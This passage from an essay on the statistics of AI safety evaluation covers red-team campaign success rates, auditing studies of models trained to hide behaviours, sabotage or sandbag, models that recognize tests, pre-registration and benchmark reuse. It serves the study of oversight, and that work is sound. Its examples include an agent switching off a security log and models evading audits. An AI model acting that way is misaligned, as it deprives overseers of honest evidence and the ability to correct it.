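But both hypotheses are false when the system has a failing group that the search misses. Zhou and colleagues show that exactly one is true, in the limit of a large budget, if the search is *consistent*, meaning that it eventually settles on failing groups whenever any exist. Random sampling combined with a model that learns where errors occur can meet this condition. A red team following hunches has no such guarantee. Even a consistent search may find nothing in its first 40 answers.

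Formally, a pass also supports only the weak claim that at least one of the groups chosen from answer m onward met the threshold.

### Science questions and clinical notes

The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, with simulated right and wrong answers. The flawed systems' accuracy in chemistry varied with the level of the question. It was 25–40% for the largest degradation and 60–77% for the smallest. Their accuracy in biology and physics stayed at or above the 85% threshold. A sound system had 92–96% accuracy in chemistry.

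The adaptive auditor wasn't given the subject labels. After each answer, it retrained a small set of neural networks on the text of the questions and used their predictions to look for weak groups. Zhou and colleagues compared it with two sampling plans fixed in advance, one spread evenly over the known groups and one based on 30 extra graded answers. They ran each condition 100 times, with a budget of 40 and at most 250 answers.

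The adaptive auditor found the failing group much more often than the fixed plans, which frequently passed flawed systems. An auditor needed only about 15 to 25 answers if it was told where the failing group was. When there was no failing group, every method usually passed the system, but the adaptive auditor took longer because it kept finding the weakest questions. Budgets of 10 and 70 gave similar results.

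An evaluator who knows the three subjects could use a stronger fixed plan than the ones compared, grading 30 random questions in each subject and rejecting the system if any subject has at least 10 wrong answers. With 90 answers in total, this test wrongly rejects a sound system at most 3% of the time and detects a subject with 60% accuracy about 82% of the time. The adaptive search is most useful when nobody knows in advance which groups to test.

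The second experiment used real output from a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems and drug use, from clinical notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The model agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% by category. The threshold was 83%, so the average looked acceptable even though 11 categories fell below it.

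Zhou and colleagues ran 40 repetitions with a budget of 40 and at most 400 answers. The adaptive search learned to concentrate on the weak categories. Its best version detected the problem more often and with fewer answers than any other method except one that was given information about those categories at the start.

### The same tests at 1 in 1,000

Failures in these experiments were common. A failing group had to make up at least 5% of inputs and have an error rate above 15% or 17%. Each category of clinical information made up only 3.6% of the comparisons, so even the worst was too small to count as a failing group by itself.

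For the coding agent, the developer could lower the minimum group size to 1% and set the permitted failure rate in each group at 1 in 1,000. Storage prompts would then be a failing group, because they make up 1% of traffic and the agent fails on 5% of them. Once the search has settled on these prompts, a bet on a 5% failure rate needs about 28 runs on average to reject the model's hypothesis. The agent's overall failure rate is 5 in 10,000, so it meets the original requirement but not this stricter one.

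To pass, the agent would still need 2,995 clean runs after the search budget, even with the most favorable bet. That is the same number as in the fixed clean test. Adaptive search greatly reduces the number of runs needed to find a concentrated failure, but this method doesn't reduce the number needed to certify a low rate.

### When a search finds nothing

Kaur evaluates an unsuccessful search by asking how often the same procedure would succeed against systems of known quality. Each trial is a *campaign*, meaning one whole adaptive search from a fresh start. An expert who tries 100 prompts, basing each on the previous answers, has completed one trial. A second trial must start over with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

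Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If n independent campaigns find nothing, the likelihood ratio for "unsafe" against "acceptable" is

likelihood ratio = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

If the rates are 0.9 and 0.1, one clean campaign gives a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. Kaur calculates that equally strong evidence would require about 4,400 fixed prompts when the unacceptable failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is half that. If the rates are 0.9 and 0.85, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, or 2/3. Five clean campaigns at these rates together provide less evidence than one at 0.9 and 0.1.

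The table assumes even odds before the search.

| Success rate against unsafe and acceptable systems | Ratio from one clean campaign | Probability unsafe after one clean campaign | After five | Chance that an acceptable system gets through two campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.11 | 10% | 0.002% | 81% |
| 0.9 and 0.85 | 0.67 | 40% | 12% | 2.3% |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
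| 0.99 and 0.9 | 0.10 | 9% | 0.001% | 1% |

A high success rate against unsafe systems therefore doesn't by itself make a clean result strong evidence. The difference between the two rates isn't the right measure of that strength either. In the last row, the rates are close, at 0.99 and 0.9, but an unsafe system escapes a campaign one-tenth as often as an acceptable one, so a clean result is strong evidence. It is also rare, since an acceptable system escapes only 10% of the time.

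A frequentist can build a pre-specified test from the same quantities. If q₁ is 0.9, a rule that requires two clean campaigns passes an unsafe system 1% of the time, whatever q₀ is. The value of q₀ determines the test's power, shown in the last column. The Bayesian calculation needs both q₁ and q₀.

Longer searches succeed more often, so the length of a campaign is part of the procedure. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. A success rate measured with a long campaign therefore doesn't apply to a short one.

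### Measuring success against unsafe systems

To estimate q₁, an evaluator needs a *positive control*, a system known to have the problem the evaluator is looking for. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their searches succeed on these systems.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models as controls, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and to avoid confessing it. In each campaign, an AI investigator questioned one model and then named ten possible behaviors. The campaign succeeded if any of the ten was right. The researchers ran 16 campaigns for each combination of model and set of tools.

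The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of campaigns with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to generate varied passages for the target to continue. Success also varied with the training method, averaging 51.3% across tools for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. To keep the chance of passing an unsafe system below 5%, an evaluator would need five campaigns that find nothing if the success rate were 51.3%, and 12 if it were 22.2%. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training best represents future systems, and that implanted behaviors may be easier to find than those that arise naturally.

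Even those numbers of campaigns may be too low, because some behaviors are much harder to find than others. With ordinary chat, the investigator found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 campaigns. In one group of models, it found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. Suppose half of all hidden behaviors are as easy to find as the animal welfare concern and half are as hard to find as the regulation bias. The average success rate is then 50%. If every behavior had that success rate, five campaigns would all miss a behavior 3% of the time. The true figure is 36%, because repeated searches keep missing the same hard cases. Using new operators and random seeds doesn't remove this dependence.

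### Measuring success against acceptable systems

Estimating q₀ requires a system already known to be acceptable, but the purpose of an evaluation is often to find out whether a system is acceptable. An acceptable system can also fail occasionally. If an agent fails only once in 10,000 runs, a long search might still find a real failure, which would count toward q₀. When no good estimate is available, Kaur recommends using an upper bound on q₀, which gives a cautious estimate of the strength of the evidence.

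The *AuditBench* success rates don't give this figure, because the investigator had to name ten behaviors every time and would also have named ten for a harmless model.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of Claude that they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, along with two benign versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 transcripts for each version, and a human auditor who didn't know which was which correctly identified all five within two hours. The agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs, so the perfect score is a result for the agent and the human together.

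Five systems are too few to measure the rates well. Three successes in three attempts give a 95% lower bound of 37% for q₁, and no false alarms in two give a 95% upper bound of 78% for q₀. Someone who picked three of the five at random as saboteurs would get all three right one time in ten. If an audit instead caught all of 14 unsafe controls and flagged none of 14 acceptable ones, the lower bound for q₁ would be 81% and the upper bound for q₀ would be 19%. One clean campaign would then give a ratio of at most about 0.24.

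False alarms can be common when the benign systems are unusual. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, asked auditors to find models that deliberately underperformed on tests. In the first phase, the auditors missed one such model and flagged all three benign models, which another team had trained to have distracting habits. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates.

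### Systems that recognize tests

A system that detects a test may behave better than it would in use. Suppose a campaign has success rates of 0.9 and 0.1 on the controls, but the system under evaluation detects half of all campaigns and does nothing wrong during those. The actual rates are then 0.45 and 0.05, so a clean campaign gives a ratio of 0.58 instead of 0.11. If the system detects every campaign, both rates are zero and the ratio is 1.

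Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to hide, and they warn that a model aware of the audit might avoid detection. OpenAI likewise says that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider that result alongside the evidence that GPT-6 Astra can recognize evaluations.

### A prior on the skill of the search

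A Bayesian can treat q₁ and q₀ as unknown and give each a prior. After n clean campaigns, the likelihood ratio is

average of (1 − q₁)ⁿ / average of (1 − q₀)ⁿ

where each average is over the distribution for that rate after the control tests. With uniform priors, the results from Treutlein and colleagues give Beta(4, 1) for q₁ and Beta(1, 3) for q₀, with means of 80% and 25%. The table shows the probability that a new system is unsafe, starting from even odds. The last column adds a 20% chance that an unsafe system would evade every campaign of this kind.

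| Clean campaigns | Rates fixed at 80% and 25% | Uncertain rates | Uncertain rates and possible evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% | 32% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 35% |
| 10 | 0.0002% | 0.4% | 47% |

Only the average rates matter after one campaign, but uncertainty about the rates matters much more after several, because a search that is worse than expected is likely to miss the problem every time. Fixing the rates at their averages makes the evidence from five clean campaigns look about 16 times stronger than it is.

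If the system might be evading the search, the probability that it is unacceptable falls slightly after the first few clean campaigns and then rises as more come back clean. This calculation assumes that acceptable systems hide nothing and therefore cause an occasional false alarm, so a long series of clean campaigns becomes more typical of a system that evades them all. Repeating the same search can't rule out evasion, so the evaluator needs a different kind of search or controls trained to evade detection.

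A frequentist can also allow for uncertainty about the search by using the lower bound of 37% for q₁. If the bound is correct, seven clean campaigns keep the chance of passing an unsafe system below 5%. The possibility that the bound is too high adds up to another 5%. This guarantee needs no prior, but it assumes that the new system is as easy to catch as the controls. The Bayesian version can include doubt about that assumption, and it gives a probability that the system is unsafe. But the 20% chance of evasion comes from the evaluator's judgment, because none of the control tests measured it.

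## Choices made outside the count

The calculations so far start from a count of failures. To get that count, an evaluator has to decide which prompts to keep, what counts as a failure and which version of the model to report. If the evaluator makes these choices after seeing results, an exact test and a posterior can both be wrong even if the arithmetic is right.

### One borderline failure

Suppose the developer plans 2,995 runs with no failures allowed, and the grader records one failure because the agent deleted a folder of temporary files without asking. Under the plan, the agent does not pass. A reviewer then notices that the agent had created those files itself and argues that deleting them isn't the forbidden action.

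If the developer agrees, the count drops to zero and the agent passes. The p-value falls from 0.20 to just under 0.05 and, with a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the agent is safe rises from 80% to 95%.

The reviewer may be right about the files, but nobody reread the 2,994 runs the grader had marked as clean. If the grader missed a failure in 1 of every 1,000 of those, about three more failures remain uncounted. A developer who can always find a reason to excuse one failure is in effect allowing one failure in 2,995 runs, which raises the error from 5% to about 20%. If the developer had written down beforehand that the agent may delete its own temporary files, the pass would be valid for that narrower definition of failure.

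Dropping a prompt because the agent failed on it has the same effect as excusing the failure. Choosing which version of the agent to report can be worse. If ten versions each have a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 and the developer gives each its own properly run test, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

These choices multiply into a large number of possible combinations. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned earlier to pull later estimates toward it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the opposite effect. Trying another combination takes seconds and costs pennies, and researchers usually leave the ones they abandoned out of the published paper.

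### What a plan has to fix

*Pre-registration* means submitting a plan to a time-stamped repository before collecting the data. For the coding agent, the plan should fix:

- the exact model version, system prompt, surrounding software and sampling settings
- the target distribution, how the evaluator draws prompts from it, and what makes a prompt invalid
- the definition of a failure, with rulings on borderline cases
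- the grader, including the version and prompt of any AI judge, and who settles disputes without knowing the current count
- the treatment of crashes, refusals, unreadable output and retries
- the number of runs or the stopping rule, and the pass criterion, with the prior if there is one
- how many versions the developer may test, and how they share the permitted error

Vaccaro's template also asks for the pilot history, meaning how many prompts and which models the researcher tried before settling on the plan.

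In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues turn pre-registration into a six-phase protocol. The evaluator sets the goals, designs the evaluation and writes a project plan, then registers all three. The remaining phases are data collection, analysis and conclusions. Pilot tests come after registration, so any changes they lead to go on the record. A final report explains every departure from the plan. Carro and colleagues apply the protocol to six examples, including a red-teaming study of GPT-3 and a customer service agent.

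Carro and colleagues accept any departure from the protocol that the evaluator can explain. The explanation lets readers see what changed, but it doesn't restore the test's error rate. A developer who excuses the temporary-files failure and documents the decision has followed the protocol, but can't claim the 5% guarantee. Carro and colleagues also say that the protocol doesn't suit very short timelines or routine evaluations whose methods are already standard.

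### A registered study and its corrections

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is a registered study of *scaffolds*, the software that surrounds a model and controls how it receives a task. It tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds. The registered plan fixed the hypotheses, the scoring and a margin of 2 percentage points within which two conditions would count as equivalent.

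Two scaffolds stayed within the margin. The third, map-reduce, which splits a question into parts and combines the answers, lowered the share of safe responses by 7.3 points. Gringras had predicted that no scaffold would affect TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but map-reduce lowered scores on it by 19.3 points. Because the prediction was registered, its failure was hard to leave out of the paper.

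Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analyzed 60,112. The exclusions included 2,000 responses from the wrong version of Gemini and 625 empty ones. A reader can check the model version without knowing whether a response was safe, so that exclusion leaves little room for choosing a result. Unreadable answers are more of a problem because, on the multiple-choice benchmarks, one scaffold lowered Gemini 3 Pro's safety score by 1.6 points if they counted as unsafe and raised it by 0.6 points if Gringras left them out.

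The questions registered in the plan as a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) mistakenly tested factual knowledge about AI. Gringras added proper sycophancy questions in an addendum and kept the originals as a control.

An earlier version of the paper also departed from the plan by detecting refusals with keywords instead of the registered AI judge. Gringras later found that the keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. In one of them, DeepSeek's score changed by −14.2 points under the keyword method but by +3.6 under the judge. In summarizing the first release, Gringras put the reliability of the models' safety rankings at 0.00. The revised paper gives a reliability of 0.25 for a combined safety score, but the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.88, so the estimate is very imprecise. Registration did not prevent these errors,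 but it gave readers a fixed plan to check the paper against.

### Registering against the next model

Pre-registration normally works because the data don't exist yet. But anyone can run a released language model at any time, so a researcher can tune a prompt until the result looks right and only then register the analysis. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers who use a model to label or judge data register the whole analysis, along with rules for which future models are eligible. The analysis that counts then uses the first eligible model released after registration.

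The three researchers from Johns Hopkins and Carnegie Mellon tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether humans or AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which of two consecutive days had fewer calories. A setup produced a false result if it labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

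Across 20 models and 11 setups, 17 of 23 false results for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries did not carry over to the next model. Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment, and on the first eligible model released afterward, 6 of 7 false results did not carry over. When they simulated a researcher who deliberately picks the most promising setup, the share that did not carry over was still at least 60%.

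In the diary task, 73% of false results failed to carry over, close to the 69% expected by chance. If the models had tossed coins, they would have picked the second day at least 53 times out of 100 only about 31% of the time. Much of the protection in that task may therefore come from collecting new answers, and new diaries might have worked as well as a new model. The method is a useful filter, but about a quarter of the false results did carry over, so it doesn't limit the error to 5%.

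The coding agent's developer can't use this method for the main verdict, because the next model will have a different failure rate. But the developer could use it for the grader, by registering the grading instructions and then scoring the transcripts with the next eligible judge model. In the period that Thomas and colleagues studied, the average wait for a new model was 14.5 days.

### Training until the evaluations pass

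A developer may run the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model during training, use the results to guide further training, and release a snapshot that passes. This applies a stopping rule to training instead of to a single evaluation. Any model released this way will have passed, whatever its failure rate, so the pass alone is weak evidence that the model is safe.

Suppose an agent fails on 5 in 1,000 prompts. A test with 2,995 fixed prompts would find about 15 failures. If further training corrects the agent's behavior on only those 15 prompts, repeating the test would find no failures, but the agent would still fail on about 5 in 1,000 new prompts. The chance of finding no failures on 2,995 new prompts would be less than one in a million. Training often improves behavior on similar prompts too, but the developer needs new prompts to measure how much.

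If a developer keeps training until the best available red team finds nothing, it is selecting a model that passes that red team's particular methods. This happens even if the developer doesn't train on the evaluation prompts and the red team keeps changing its methods, though both precautions help. Holding back some evaluations until the end is a stronger safeguard. But if the model fails one of these and the developer fixes the problem and tests again, that evaluation has started to guide the training.

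### Reusing a hidden test set

Scores reveal information about the test questions even when the questions are kept secret, so secrecy doesn't fully solve the problem. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues helped start the study of this problem in 2015. If someone chooses k models in advance, the number of questions needed to score them all accurately grows in proportion to log k. If each model can depend on earlier scores, the number may have to grow in proportion to √k. Going from 100 models to 10,000 doubles the first requirement and multiplies the second by ten.

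Also in 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a partial solution called the "Ladder", which reports a new score only when it clearly beats the best so far. This brings the requirement back to log k. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection weakens when a leaderboard ranks models on several criteria, because many more submissions can be the best on at least one of them. Once the number of criteria is proportional to log k, the requirement returns to √k.

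They also attacked four language-model benchmarks. Their attacker submitted thousands of random rules for choosing between two models on each prompt, then used the feedback to combine the rules by majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed the task scores of each submission that no earlier submission had beaten on every task, the final rule ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials. When the leaderboard revealed only new overall records, this happened in 48.5% of trials.

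These were deliberate attacks. Allouah and Duchi note that a review of more than 100 Kaggle competitions found little evidence of severe overfitting, and they do not settle how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

An outside evaluator can safely reuse hidden prompts to test the coding agent if it tells the developer only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass or after ten versions. The developer submits a fourth version only after three fails, so that version can't depend on which prompts caused them. The chance that any unsafe version passes is therefore at most the sum of the ten error rates. Setting each error rate at 0.5% keeps the total within 5% and requires 5,296 clean runs per version, on the same 5,296 prompts each time. However, the developer doesn't learn what to fix. If the evaluator shares even one failing transcript, the next version can depend on the hidden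 prompts, and the 5% limit is no longer guaranteed.

### Picking the best score

The best of several scores usually overstates performance, because the top scorer tends to have been lucky. Suppose ten versions of the agent all fail in 1 of 1,000 runs, and each gets 3,000 runs. Each version averages three failures, but the best of the ten averages only 0.7, or about 0.24 in 1,000, which is roughly a quarter of the true rate.

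Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured this effect for prompts that a search program had tuned to raise scores on mathematics and law questions. Reporting the best prompt's score overstated performance by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points relative to their reference value. Their correction, SIREN, starts with a fixed shortlist of prompts and a separate pool of questions. It repeatedly splits the pool, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score the result. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points, but the comparison favored it because the reference value used its weighting rule.

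SIREN would not help if no prompt on the shortlist produced a failure. It calculates uncertainty from the variation in scores, so its interval would have zero width, as with the usual error bars. For rare failures, it is simpler to pick the winner and then run an exact test on it with new prompts.

### Modeling the selection

A Bayesian can reply that none of this requires a plan, as long as the developer reports everything they tried. The analyst can then compute the posterior from all the results, including the unfavorable ones.

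To test this, suppose half of all models fail in 1 of 10,000 runs and half in 1 of 1,000. A developer tests ten snapshots of one model, which are so similar that they all have the same failure rate. Each snapshot gets 2,995 runs, and only one snapshot completes them without a failure.

| What the developer reports | Probability that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| One snapshot passed, with no mention of the others | 93.7% |
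| Ten snapshots took the test and at least one passed | 71% |
| One snapshot passed and nine failed | 0.01% |

A full report does correct the error, as the reply claims, and the correction here is very large. But its size also depends on how similar the snapshots are. If their failure rates were independent, the nine failed tests would give no evidence about the snapshot that passed, and its probability of being safe would be 93.7% in every row. Real snapshots fall somewhere between independent and identical, so a Bayesian analysis needs a prior for their similarity as well as a complete log.

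Grading choices can go into the model too. A developer who concludes that the temporary-files case is equally likely to be a failure or not can average the two posterior probabilities, 80% and 95%, to get 87.5%. This works for one documented dispute, but if the developer tried several grading rules and kept no record of them, nobody can model how the developer chose among them.

### Failures nobody foresaw

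A strict plan counts only the failures that someone thought of in advance. If the coding agent completes its 2,995 runs without deleting any data, it passes, even if a reader of the transcripts finds that it twice switched off a security log.

Carro and colleagues answer that registration still allows exploration and only shows which decisions came before the data. For a safety test, the developer can also let any serious surprise block the release. Only changes that make passing easier can raise the chance of passing an unsafe agent, so the 5% limit still holds, though more safe agents will fail.

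Claims about how often the new failure occurs need new runs, because patterns found by searching through results are often accidental. If three failures fall at random among 20 equally common kinds of task, there is about a 15% chance that at least two land on the same kind. A developer could easily mistake this coincidence for a weakness in the agent.

The usual solution is to explore first, then write the plan and confirm the findings on fresh runs. A developer who has 8,000 runs could use 3,258 for exploration and 4,742 for a registered test that allows one failure. An agent that fails in 1 of 10,000 runs would pass that test 92% of the time. It would pass 99% of the time if the developer instead used almost all the runs for a test that allows three failures. The chance to discover a kind of failure that the plan would otherwise leave out is probably worth the loss of seven percentage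 points.

Gringras investigated the surprisingly large drop under map-reduce and found that the scaffold usually removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing on the parts. Restoring the options in new runs on 200 questions recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none for a fifth, Llama 4. Without those runs, a reader could have taken the whole drop as a sign that the models had become less safe.
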